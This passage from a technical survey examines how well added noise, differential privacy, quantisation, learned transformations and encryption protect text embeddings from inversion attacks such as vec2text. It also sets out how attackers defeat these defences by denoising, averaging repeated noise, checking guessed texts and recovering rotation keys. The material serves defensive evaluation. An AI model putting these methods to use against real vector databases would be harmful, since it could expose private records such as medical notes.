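Vec2text's corrector uses the entire difference between the target vector and the vector of its latest guess. When a guess has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, the two vectors are √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14 apart. At λ = 0.01, the noise is twice as long as this difference, so most of what the corrector receives is noise. With the same noise, a search engine would almost never rank a document that scores 0.6 above one that scores 0.7.

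Search also fails at λ = 0.1. The largest of a million random errors is usually almost five times the standard deviation, so the score of at least one irrelevant document rises by nearly 0.5. At λ = 0.01, the largest rise is only about 0.05. Because the largest error grows with the number of documents, search fails at a lower noise level in a large collection than in a small one.

The right λ also depends on the length of the vectors. If an encoder's vectors have length 10, noise with λ = 0.1 affects them only as much as λ = 0.01 affects vectors of length 1. A value that works for one encoder may therefore be far too small or far too large for another.

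### The 2023 test and its replication

Morris and colleagues added noise to GTR vectors and ran vec2text for ten rounds. They measured search quality on the BEIR datasets with texts cut to 32 tokens. This truncation lowers nDCG@10 even without noise.

| λ | BLEU of the reconstructions | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 0.723 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 0.103 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

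At λ = 0.01, BLEU fell by 87% and search quality by only 2%. The loss in search quality varied between datasets. nDCG@10 fell from 0.879 to 0.875 on Quora and from 0.205 to 0.192, or about 6%, on the news collection Robust04.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives λ = 0.1 as the noise level that preserves search and lowers BLEU by 10%, but the appendix reports that result at λ = 0.001, so an operator who used λ = 0.1 would make the database useless for search.

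Seputis, Langerak and colleagues repeated the test on five of the datasets, using 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents from each. They found the same pattern, and λ = 0.01 again gave the best balance. Their BLEU scores were lower, probably because they chose datasets on which vec2text does worse even without noise. They warn that the operator must tune λ carefully, since too much noise can easily damage search.

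Both tests were flawed because the inverter had been trained only on clean vectors. The results therefore show how noise affects an attacker who doesn't know about it or who uses a ready-made inverter unchanged. Morris and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and suggested that training with noise might help. They also pointed out that a low BLEU score does not rule out coarser inferences, such as which area of medicine a note concerns.

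### Inverters trained on noisy vectors

Zhuang and colleagues trained a new vec2text inverter on noisy vectors from DPR, the search encoder they had built on BERT. They set the noise level λ to 0.1, which had ruined search with GTR. With DPR, the share of questions with an answer in the first ten passages fell only from 74.8% to 73.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

| Inverter trained on | Vectors attacked | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
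|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean vectors | Clean | 54.6% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Clean vectors | Noisy | 0% | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Noisy vectors | Noisy | 0.7% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Noisy vectors | Clean | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Zhuang and colleagues concluded that noise still works as a defence when the attacker trains on noisy vectors. This conclusion was too strong, because the inverter trained on noisy vectors did poorly even on clean ones, which suggests that it had not learned to use all the available information. Even so, its token F1 of 0.55 on noisy vectors means that an attacker would recover about half the words.

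They suggest that DPR tolerated more noise than GTR because DPR uses dot products instead of cosine similarity. Vector length may be the more direct cause. Encoders trained with dot products don't need to scale their vectors to length 1, and noise at λ = 0.1 changes a long vector only slightly.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, by Wang, Cui and colleagues, tested a more capable attacker in August 2026. The attacker never sees a clean vector but can query an encoder that adds fresh noise to every vector it returns. This hinders vec2text, because the target and the guess both contain noise. At λ = 0.01, the noise in the difference between them has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the target alone.

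Wang and colleagues put a denoiser in front of vec2text. This small network takes a noisy vector y, computes a correction r(y) and adds it to y. The usual way to train a denoiser is to compare its output with the clean vector, which this attacker doesn't have. Wang and colleagues instead minimised

‖r(y)‖² + 2λ² div r(y)

The divergence, div r(y), measures how the correction changes as y changes. It is negative when the correction pulls nearby vectors closer together. The first term penalises large corrections, and the second rewards those that reduce random scatter. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a result in statistics, shows that, apart from a constant, this quantity equals on average the squared distance between the output and the clean vector.

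For example, suppose the denoiser can only shrink the vector by a fraction a, so that r(y) = −ay. The divergence is then −768a, and the best choice is a = 768λ²/‖y‖². For a clean vector of length 1 and λ = 0.01, a is about 7%. The attacker can calculate a from the noisy vector alone. A neural network can do better by learning which directions rarely vary between real texts. The trained denoiser reduced the mean squared error by 29% for GTR and 24% for GTE.

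Wang and colleagues trained the denoiser first alone, then together with the inverter so that it would preserve the details needed to reconstruct text. The table gives their results for λ = 0.01 and texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Inverter | Vectors attacked | Token F1, GTR | BLEU, GTR | Token F1, GTE | BLEU, GTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors | Clean | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
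| Vec2text trained on clean vectors | Noisy | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | Noisy | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| With a denoiser trained separately | Noisy | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| With a denoiser trained jointly | Noisy | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

As in the DPR test, training on noisy vectors alone helped the attack only a little. With the denoiser, the attack regained most of the accuracy it had lost to noise. On GTR, it reached 89% of the token F1 and 78% of the BLEU score that vec2text achieved without noise. The paper does not report exact-match rates or counts of names, so it is unclear how often the remaining errors would affect the details an attacker wants.

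The attack also worked on texts unlike those in its training data. On medical exam questions, token F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.53 for the inverter trained on noisy vectors without a denoiser. On news articles, token F1 was only 0.33, but vec2text reached only 0.43 on them without noise.

Wang and colleagues trained the system at λ = 0.01 and tested it at other noise levels. When they doubled the noise to 0.02, token F1 fell only from 0.77 to 0.72 and BLEU from 0.49 to 0.40. An owner who chose a slightly different λ for each vector would therefore gain little extra protection against this attack.

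### Checking guesses against a noisy vector

Many encoders are public, so an attacker can often embed guesses without noise and compare them with the stored vectors. If the noise in those vectors is mild enough for search to work, the attacker can still check guesses this way.

Suppose the attacker has to choose between the right text, with vector e, and a near miss, with vector v. Both scores contain noise from the same stored vector, so much of the error cancels. The lead of the right text is

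(1 − e·v) + λ(e − v)·z

If e and v have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the first term is 0.01. The second term has a standard deviation of λ times the distance between e and v, or 0.0014 at λ = 0.01. The first term is seven times that standard deviation, so the near miss would practically never win. Even with a similarity of 0.999, it would win only about 1% of the time. At λ = 0.1, a near miss with a similarity of 0.99 would win 24% of the time.

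Noise at λ = 0.01 therefore offers almost no protection to a record such as "Anna Berg was admitted on 3 May" if the attacker knows the standard wording and has a list of patients. The noise lowers the correct sentence's cosine similarity to the stored vector from 1, but the attacker can calculate the expected value, which for vectors of length 1 is 1/√(1 + 768λ²), or about 0.96.

ZSInvert uses this kind of comparison throughout its search to rank candidate texts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four encoders with noise levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, giving the attacker a noise-free copy of each encoder. Noise of 0.01 defeats a vec2text inverter trained on clean vectors, but noise up to that level hardly changed how much text ZSInvert recovered.

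ZSInvert may have done so much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests partly because of their threat model. If the attacker can query only the noisy encoder, every guess has its own random error, and these errors do not cancel. The typical error in comparing two near-identical guesses then rises from 0.0014 to about 0.015. With hundreds of candidates at each step, the search will often choose one that scored well only because of its random error. Adding noise to an encoder's replies could therefore help the owner somewhat if the encoder is private, but not if it is public.

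### What differential privacy promises

Tests can show only how noise performs against existing attacks. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Its local form applies to each text separately. Let M be a random procedure that turns a text into a stored vector. M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

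Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Seeing a single stored vector can change an attacker's odds between any two possible source texts by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose an attacker thinks that Anna Berg was admitted on either 3 May or 5 May, with equal probability. With ε = 1, seeing the vector can raise the attacker's confidence in one date to at most 73%. With ε = 10, the limit is 99.995%.

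A strong local differential privacy guarantee conflicts with search, whatever method the owner uses to achieve it. Suppose a search returns every document that scores above some threshold, and a relevant document passes 90% of the time. With ε = 1, a document about anything else must pass at least 90%/e ≈ 33% of the time. In a database of one million documents, the search would return at least about 330,000 irrelevant ones. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) notes that local differential privacy often makes text embeddings much less useful, because it has to make any two texts nearly indistinguishable, however different they are.

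Researchers therefore often use metric differential privacy, which lets the limit depend on the distance between the texts:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × dist(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The distance is usually the straight-line distance between the two clean vectors. A guarantee based on this distance seems well suited to search, since it protects the difference between two similar records but lets a search engine tell a medical note from a football report. However, *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) describes it as a relaxation of the ordinary guarantee, in which protection varies with distance instead of covering the worst case.

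The value of ε also can't be interpreted without the distance measure. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) points out that a study has to state the measure and its scale together with ε. If an owner multiplies every vector by ten, all distances grow tenfold, and the same ε allows the odds to change far more. Some methods protect individual words instead of whole vectors, and add up the distances between corresponding words to get the distance between two sentences. Their ε isn't comparable with one for a sentence vector.

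### Why the guarantee needs so much noise

The standard way to provide metric privacy for vectors is to add noise z with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), as *DP-MIND* (2026) does. This density is highest for short noise vectors, but a high-dimensional space has far more volume at greater distances. For vectors with d entries, the noise length r therefore has a probability density proportional to r^(d−1) × exp(−εr), and the average length is d/ε.

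Suppose a database owner wants a noisy vector to change an attacker's odds between any two texts by no more than a factor of e. Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so ε has to be 0.5. For vectors with 768 entries, the noise then has an average length of 1,536, and the typical error in a similarity score is 1,536/√768 ≈ 55. The true scores lie between −1 and 1, so the search ranking would be almost random.

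Choosing ε to keep search usable gives an equally poor result. To keep the typical error at 0.01, the owner needs an ε of about 2,800. For two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the guarantee then allows an attacker's odds on which text is right to change by a factor of e³⁹⁰, so the attacker could be certain of the answer while the guarantee still holds.

The difficulty comes largely from the number of dimensions. The guarantee has to hold in whichever direction two texts differ, so this method adds noise in all 768 dimensions. The threshold example shows only that local privacy with a small ε ruins search. It doesn't rule out a better way to provide metric privacy, perhaps by adding less noise in the directions that matter most for search.

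### Tests of differential privacy

Kim and colleagues tested two metric privacy methods against Zero2Text and ALGEN, using medical texts and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose vectors have 1,536 entries. The table shows the results for the Laplace noise described above. The noise lengths and score errors are calculated from the formula, before any rescaling of the vectors.

| ε/d | ε | Average noise length | Typical error in the score | ROUGE-L, Zero2Text | ROUGE-L, ALGEN |
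|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1,536 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 768 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 384 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Zero2Text's scores with the second method, the Purkayastha mechanism, were within 0.005 of these values. The random-noise baseline is 0.10 for Zero2Text and 0.09 for ALGEN, and only the part of each score above it reflects information from the stolen vectors.

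At ε/d = 4, the noise vector is about as long as in the λ = 0.01 tests on GTR. Noise of this length removed most of vec2text's BLEU score but had almost no effect on Zero2Text, which also ranks candidate texts by similarity. Even at ε/d = 1, where the noise is as long as the original vector, Zero2Text kept about 83% of its advantage over the random baseline.

The strongest setting removed about three-quarters of that advantage. Kim and colleagues' figures therefore show that the noise was working, although they emphasise that Zero2Text still did about as well as ALGEN does without any defence. ALGEN's undefended score was already low. The remaining problem is the effect on search, which they did not measure. A typical error of 0.10 in similarity scores would raise the scores of some irrelevant documents in a large collection by 0.4 or more.

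With ε = 384, the formal guarantee allows the odds between two texts with a similarity of 0.99 to change by a factor of up to e⁵⁴, but noise of this length would typically shift the odds towards the right text by a factor of only about 2.6. The formal limit is so much larger because it has to cover extremely unlikely draws of the noise. A huge ε therefore does not by itself show that a defence is useless, but it leaves the owner relying on tests against known attacks, as with ordinary noise.

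### The best measured trade-offs

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 tested either an attack adapted to the noise or search quality, but not both on the same noisy vectors. In their 2025 replication, Seputis and colleagues measured both inversion and search quality and found that λ = 0.01 gave the best trade-off for GTR, but they used an inverter that had not been adapted to the noise. Wang and colleagues tested an adapted attack in 2026, as did Kim and colleagues, but neither group measured search quality.

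Combining results for GTR gives a rough picture. At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2% in the 2023 test. The share of its original BLEU score that vec2text kept at that level depended on the attacker:

| Attacker's preparation | Share of BLEU kept at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| None, 2023 test | 13% |
| None, 2026 test | 22% |
| Trained on noisy vectors, 2026 test | 31% |
| Trained with a denoiser, 2026 test | 78% |

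The GTR vectors in these tests may also have been easier to protect than those in a real database. Wang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.918 between clean and noisy GTR vectors, compared with the 0.964 expected for vectors of length 1. This implies a length of about 0.64, so the noise was stronger relative to the vectors. The 2023 test may have had the same problem, since the code left out GTR's last layer. The same λ would probably protect vectors scaled to length 1 less well.

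Among the tests that include both search and some adaptation, the 2024 test on DPR is still the most favourable to noise. The answer rate fell by 1.8 percentage points, and the retrained inverter recovered about half the words. Nobody has reported running the denoising attack on that encoder. An operator who wants to rely on noise would need to test it with their own encoder and collection, against both a denoising inverter and a search with clean guesses.

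### Averaging repeated noise

All these tests gave the attacker one noisy vector for each hidden text. An attacker who has several vectors of the same text, each with independent noise, can average them. Averaging preserves the text's own vector but partly cancels the noise, so the average of n copies has noise of λ/√n. A hundred copies at λ = 0.1 are therefore as revealing as one at λ = 0.01.

An owner could accidentally create several noisy copies of the same vector. If the software adds new noise whenever it rebuilds the index, a thief with a year of weekly backups has 52 noisy vectors for every unchanged document. Averaging them would reduce noise of 0.1 to about 0.014. The same document may also be stored in several folders, with a different noisy vector for each copy.

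An encoder that adds fresh noise to every reply creates a different risk, because an attacker can submit the same text repeatedly and average the replies. As Wang and colleagues point out, this reveals the clean vector only of a text the attacker already has, but it still helps the attacker check guesses. Averaging many replies for each guess removes nearly all the noise from the guess's vector, so the noise in the difference between the guess and target vectors falls from 0.39 to about 0.28. The errors of similar guesses then cancel again. Averaging 100 replies per guess requires 100 times as many queries.

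An attacker can also estimate the noise level λ by repeating a query. With 768-dimensional vectors, ten replies to the same text are enough to estimate λ to within about 1%, so keeping it secret does little to hinder someone training a denoiser.

Under differential privacy, the privacy losses from repeated releases add up. If an owner releases ten independently noised vectors of a text, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee weakens to ε = 10. In the example of Anna Berg's admission date, the limit on the attacker's confidence rises from 73% to 99.995%.

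To prevent attackers from averaging out the noise, the owner can draw it once and reuse the same noisy vector in every rebuild and backup. The owner can also generate the noise from the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same noise. Identical documents then have identical vectors, which reveals duplicates, and anyone who steals the key can reproduce the noise for a guessed text. Neither method fully protects the texts when the owner changes encoders, because the new vectors need new noise and an attacker with both the old and the new database has two independent sources of information about every text.

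## Tests of quantisation and learned transformations

Quantisation rounds the numbers in a vector without adding random noise, so the same text always gets the same rounded vector and an attacker gains nothing by averaging several copies. Other defences train a network to transform the vector so that it hides the text but stays useful. In several tests, existing inverters recovered almost nothing from vectors protected by either approach, but few of those attackers had adapted to the defence.

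### Eight-bit quantisation

A vector database can store each number as a whole number from −127 to 127, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. If m is the largest absolute value in the vector e, the database stores

q = round(127 × e / m)

and multiplies q by m/127 to restore approximate values. For example, (0.12, −0.05, 0.03) becomes (127, −53, 32), which the database restores as (0.1200, −0.0501, 0.0302). Zeropoint quantisation also shifts the numbers so that the smallest becomes −128 and the largest 127. It would store the same vector as (127, −128, −8).

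Seputis, Li and colleagues ran the released vec2text inverter on GTR vectors quantised by each method. The table shows the results for the first method. All the zeropoint scores were within 0.006 of these.

| Dataset | BLEU, full precision | BLEU, 8 bits | nDCG@10, full precision | nDCG@10, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.591 | 0.190 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| FiQA | 0.385 | 0.160 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
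| NFCorpus | 0.631 | 0.207 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Quora | 0.359 | 0.273 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| SciFact | 0.566 | 0.242 | 0.261 | 0.256 |

Search quality hardly changed, while BLEU fell by about two-thirds on ArguAna and NFCorpus but by only a quarter on Quora. The inverter was already weak on Quora, probably because the questions are much shorter than its training passages.

The attacker in this test knew nothing about the quantisation and used an inverter trained on full-precision vectors. Seputis and colleagues point out that an attacker could train on quantised vectors or remove some of the rounding error, but they did not test either.

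The drop is also surprisingly large. In a vector of 768 numbers with length 1, the largest entry is typically about 0.12, which gives a rounding error of length about 0.008. Noise at λ = 0.001 is more than three times as long, yet it reduced vec2text's BLEU score by only a tenth in the 2023 test. An unusually large entry would make the rounding coarser, but even an entry of 0.5 would only raise the error to about the level of that noise. Something other than rounding may have contributed to the drop, so the result needs an independent check.

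Rounding does not stop an attacker from checking guesses. The attacker can embed a guess, round the embedding with the same formula and compare it with the stored row. Unlike with added noise, the right text reproduces the stored numbers exactly, apart from small differences between machines.

### Product quantisation and shorter vectors

Product quantisation can save more space by rounding several numbers together. The database cuts each vector into short pieces and uses a clustering algorithm to find 256 typical pieces for each position, which form that position's codebook. It replaces each piece with the number of the most similar codebook entry. For example, if a vector starts with (0.9, 0.1) and the most similar entry in the first codebook is entry 17, (0.8, 0.2), the database stores 17 and uses (0.8, 0.2) when it calculates similarities.

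Zhuang and colleagues applied this method to DPR vectors of 768 numbers, split into pieces of one or three numbers. For comparison, the table includes their 256-number version of DPR, which has an extra layer to shorten the vector.

| What the database stored | Index size | Answer in first ten | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 numbers | 61 GB | 74.8% | 43.0% | 0.91 | 0.792 |
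| 768 codes | 16 GB | 74.9% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.022 |
| 256 codes | 5 GB | 74.0% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.025 |
| 256 numbers | 21 GB | 73.1% | 5.9% | 0.60 | 0.280 |

Product quantisation seems to be an almost perfect defence here, but the result for 768 codes is hard to believe. Each piece is a single number, so the method amounts to 8-bit rounding with 256 learned levels. The restored vector should be nearly identical to the original, so an inverter should still be able to recover the text from it.

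Zhuang and colleagues retrained vec2text for each encoder, but do not say whether it received the restored vectors or the codes. They describe the quantised vectors as having 768 and 256 dimensions, which suggests that it received the codes. A code is only a label, so entry 17 in a codebook need not resemble entry 18. The test may therefore show only that vec2text cannot learn from labels. A thief who copies the whole index would normally get the codebooks too, because the database needs them for search, and could look up every code. The rounding is coarser with 256 codes per vector than with 768, but each vector still has 2,048 bits, more than four times the number needed to encode a 32-token text.

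The retrained inverter therefore regained nothing, but it may not have attacked the vectors in the form a competent attacker would use. The evidence that shortening vectors hinders inversion is stronger. BLEU fell from 0.792 to 0.280 even though the attacker could query the 256-number encoder and retrained vec2text on its output. Zhuang and colleagues trained the shortening layer as part of the encoder, so this result doesn't cover a database that drops entries from finished vectors.

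### Adversarial training

Song and Raghunathan also considered adversarial training as a defence in 2020. In this approach, the owner trains the encoder together with a simulated attacker. The attacker learns to recover the text from the vectors, and the encoder learns to lower

task loss − α × attacker's loss

The first term keeps the vectors useful for a task such as search, and the second rewards the encoder when the attacker fails. A larger α puts more weight on privacy.

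The encoder learns to resist only the inverter it is trained against. Once training ends, the encoder is fixed, and a real attacker can train a different inverter against it for as long as they like.

### How Eguard works

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called Eguard in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*. Eguard leaves the encoder unchanged and passes each vector e through a separate 24-layer transformer, which produces a protected vector ê of the same size that the owner stores in place of e.

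The second network learns to reduce the mutual information between the text and ê. Nobody can calculate this directly for real texts, so Eguard estimates it. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress texts and restore them, first turns each text into a vector z. Another network, S, then gives a score to each pair of z and ê. Measured in natural units instead of bits, the mutual information satisfies

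I(z; ê) ≥ E[S(z, ê)] − log E[exp S(z′, ê)]

The first E is an average over matching pairs, and the second is an average over pairs of ê and the vector z′ of a randomly chosen text. If S gives every pair the same score c, the right-hand side is c − log(eᶜ) = 0. It rises when S learns to score matching pairs higher than random ones. Training adjusts S to raise this estimate and the protecting network to lower it.

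This is still adversarial training, with S in place of the simulated inverter, and it has the same weakness. The estimate is a lower bound, so a value near zero may mean that ê reveals little about the text, or only that S failed to detect the connection. The autoencoder may also lose details of the text, in which case the estimate doesn't measure what ê reveals about them.

Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, a revised version for the AAAI conference in 2026, train the protecting network to minimise

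task loss + α × I_global + β × I_local

I_global is the estimate above. I_local is a similar estimate for keywords and their antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold". Lowering it keeps their protected vectors distinct. The 2024 paper describes training as maximising the information about the text, which is the opposite of its stated aim. The 2026 version corrects this.

### What the Eguard tests found

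Liu and colleagues attacked vectors from T5, RoBERTa, MPNet, three Llama models and Gemma 2. Their main inverter was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The table shows the results for T5.

| Task | Token F1, original vectors | Token F1, protected vectors | Task score, original vectors | Task score, protected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 0.939 | 0.048 | 94.3% | 93.8% |
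| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.965 | 0.054 | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Finding duplicate questions | 0.982 | 0.036 | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Summarising news articles | 0.952 | 0.036 | 39.6% | 38.3% |

Summaries are scored with ROUGE, which here measures the share of words in common with a human summary. The other scores are accuracy. Results were similar with larger inverters built on Llama and Gemma. On film reviews embedded with OpenAI's three encoders, token F1 fell from 0.84–0.94 to 0.04–0.05. A differential privacy method also lowered token F1 on film reviews embedded with T5, to 0.068, but it cut the accuracy of sentiment judgements to 54.6%, barely better than guessing. When Liu and colleagues replaced the mutual information loss with an ordinary adversarial loss, accuracy fell below 92% and the protection was weaker.

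It is unclear whether the inverters in these main tests trained on original or protected vectors. The 2024 paper also describes two attackers who had full access to the defence. One trained an inverter on a large set of protected vectors and reached a token F1 of about 0.06. The other trained a network to turn protected vectors back into the originals, then inverted the results and recovered less than 8% of the tokens. The 2026 paper mentions robustness to adaptive attacks but leaves the tests to the extended version.

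These scores are suspiciously low. Li and colleagues' GPT-2 inverter reached a token F1 of 0.18 on film reviews while mostly repeating common words. An attacker who learned nothing from protected vectors should still match some words by chance by writing typical sentences. Unless Liu and colleagues scored the output more strictly, a token F1 of 0.06 suggests that the inverter failed to train properly, in which case the score is weak evidence of how much text the vectors contain. The scores on original vectors are unusually high. Liu and colleagues trained the inverter on the same dataset that they attacked, possibly including the test texts, which would explain how it reached 0.939 on film reviews.

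The task scores suggest that the protected vectors still contain plenty of information. A decoder summarised news articles almost as well from their protected vectors as from the originals. With two differential privacy methods, the ROUGE score was only about 19%. An attacker with enough articles and summaries could train the same kind of decoder and learn from a stolen vector what the article was about.

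Protected vectors that can be used to identify duplicate questions 96.7% of the time can also be used to check guesses. An attacker with a copy of the protecting network can pass candidate questions through it and look for the closest stored vector. If the owner can still use the protected vectors to classify texts by opinion or diagnosis, an attacker can use them to infer the same private information.

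The defence may also fail to preserve usefulness on tasks it was not trained on. A network trained on T5 vectors gave weaker protection and lower accuracy on MPNet vectors, and vice versa. An owner would therefore have to train the defence for their own encoder. In tests with T5 and MPNet, training with the defence took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long as training without it.

### Learned noise

A learned defence can also decide where to add noise. The method in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, called SPARSE, starts with a list of words that the owner wants to protect. It takes sentences containing those words and makes a copy of each without them. It then learns a mask, a number mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vector. A classifier has to distinguish the originals from the copies using only the entries that the mask lets through, and a penalty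 keeps those entries few. After rescaling the mask, the method adds noise z with probability density proportional to

exp(−ε √(Σᵢ zᵢ² / (mᵢ + 0.000001)))

Entries that reveal the most about the listed words therefore receive the most noise. The table compares this with equal noise in all directions, using GTR vectors, vec2text and FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers.

| ε | Sensitive words recovered, equal noise | Sensitive words recovered, SPARSE | Search score, equal noise | Search score, SPARSE |
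|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77% | 77% | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 40 | 69% | 68% | 0.335 | 0.339 |
| 20 | 56% | 53% | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 10 | 35% | 32% | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 13% | 8% | 0.106 | 0.149 |

The mask helped at every level, but only slightly where search still worked well. At ε = 20, search kept 97% of its original score, but the attack still recovered more than half of the sensitive words. Reducing recovery to 32% lowered the search score by almost a third.

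The improvement was greater for some details in medical notes. At ε = 10, the attack recovered the patient's sex in 28% of cases, compared with 43% for equal noise and 88% without protection. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the inverter must often have left the word out or got it wrong. An attacker trained only to predict the patient's sex might do much better.

The choice of attack also affected the results. On a set of short sentences, vec2text recovered 60% of the sensitive words from unprotected embeddings, and Song and Raghunathan's word classifier recovered 53%. With SPARSE at ε = 5, vec2text recovered 4% and the classifier 18%, so testing with vec2text alone would have overstated the protection.

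A variant called SPARSE-WB, for "white-box", does better, cutting recovery on the same sentences from 19% to 12% at ε = 10. "White-box" here means that the defender has inside knowledge of the attacker's model and uses it to decide where to put the noise.

An entry with a mask value of 0 receives only a thousandth as much noise as one with a value of 1. An attacker who trained on protected vectors could learn to rely on these nearly clean entries, but the main experiments don't report testing such an attacker. Protection also depends on which words the owner lists. Masks for particular weekdays reduced recovery of those words by 76%, of similar words by 46% and of unrelated words by 12%.

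*TextCrafter* (2025) relies partly on secrecy. The defender trains a private network to choose the perturbation and a classifier to detect personal information, and the attacker has access to neither. In one scenario, a device embeds a user's prompt and sends it to a language model in the cloud, and an attacker with access to the device's memory steals the vector. That attacker might also be able to copy the private network. Even without a copy, anyone who can submit texts and see their protected vectors can collect pairs to train an inverter.

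### Testing against an adaptive attacker

The text that an attack recovers is only a lower bound on what a vector reveals, because another attack may recover more. For example, Zhuang and colleagues multiplied every DPR vector by −2.6 and treated that number as a secret key. Search results stayed identical, while vec2text's exact-match rate fell from 54.6% to 0% and its BLEU score from 0.853 to 0.011. But the vectors had lost no information. An attacker can estimate the size of the multiplier by comparing the average length of the stolen vectors with that of vectors for public texts, then try both signs.

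The table shows what the attacker could do in each test.

| Defence | Knew of the defence | Could query the protected encoder | Retrained on protected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | No | No | No |
| Product quantisation | Yes, but may not have used the codebooks | Yes | Yes |
| Vectors of 256 numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplying by −2.6 | No | No | No |
| Eguard, stronger attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
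| SPARSE | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| TextCrafter | Not the private network | No | Not reported |

A fair test would give the attacker everything except secret keys, as cryptographers do. The attacker would train a new inverter on protected vectors, with as much data and computation as researchers normally use for unprotected ones. They would also try to undo the protection before inverting, for example by looking up codes, estimating a mask or training a denoiser on the protected vectors, as in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*.

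The attacker should also guess candidate texts, pass each one through the defence, and compare the result with the stored vector. The test should include simple classifiers too, since a defence that stops an inverter from reconstructing sentences may still reveal a name or a diagnosis.

The researchers then need to check that the attack itself works. It should score at least as well as a language model that never sees the vector, and its results should approach those on unprotected vectors as the protection weakens. Several training runs would show how much of a difference is due to chance. Finally, the researchers should measure search quality on the same protected vectors, using collections not used to train the defence. The 256-number encoder has come closest of the defences in the table to passing such a test, although Zhuang and colleagues used only one collection and one kind of attack.

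## Encrypted vector search: what is proved and what it costs

For a good encryption scheme, cryptographers can prove that an attacker without the secret key learns almost nothing, whatever inverter they train, as long as some well-studied mathematical problem is hard. Search makes such a proof difficult because the database has to find the stored vectors closest to a query. Some schemes let the server see how encrypted vectors compare, and run almost as fast as ordinary search. Others hide the comparisons too, but need far more computation and network traffic.

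### Encryption at rest

A standard cipher such as AES turns a vector into bytes that look random to anyone without the key. To define its security, cryptographers imagine an attacker who picks two messages of equal length and receives the encryption of one. The cipher is secure if no feasible attack identifies which message was encrypted noticeably more often than guessing would. Even almost identical vectors therefore have unrelated ciphertexts, so a database can't rank them by similarity without decrypting them.

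A server with an encrypted disk decrypts the vectors when it loads them into memory. A thief who takes only the disk gets nothing useful, but an intruder or a curious administrator on the running server can see the original vectors. IronCore Labs, which sells encryption software for vectors, points out that disk encryption in a cloud service only really protects hard drives that someone removes from the servers.

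*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found that the major vector database vendors encrypt only disks and network connections. Weaviate, for example, recommends disk encryption but keeps vectors unencrypted in memory. IronCore Labs' product Cloaked AI encrypts vectors before they reach the database and still allows search, but the paper overlooks it and describes such encryption as absent from industry.

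### Secret rotations and scaling

The simplest way to search protected vectors is to rotate both the vectors and the queries with a secret matrix T. In two dimensions, the owner might replace (x, y) with (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

| Text | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) |

The inner product of the two original vectors is 0.6. For the rotated vectors it is 0.6 × (−0.28) + 0.8 × 0.96, which is also 0.6.

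An attacker who knows both texts can work out T. Text A gives its first column directly, (0.6, 0.8). If the second column is (b, d), text B gives two equations:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8b = −0.28

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8d = 0.96

The solutions are b = −0.8 and d = 0.6, and the attacker can now reverse the rotation for every other row. For vectors of 768 numbers, the attacker needs 768 suitable pairs.

An attacker can also steal the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues rotated 500 GTR vectors of Wikipedia texts with a random matrix and ran vec2text on them.

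| Vectors | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.207 |
| Rotated | 0.073 |
| Rotated, then restored with the stolen key | 0.215 |

Vectors with heavy random noise added also scored 0.073, so vec2text probably learned nothing from the rotated vectors. Reversing the rotation restores the original vectors apart from rounding, so the small gain over 0.207 probably reflects variation between runs.

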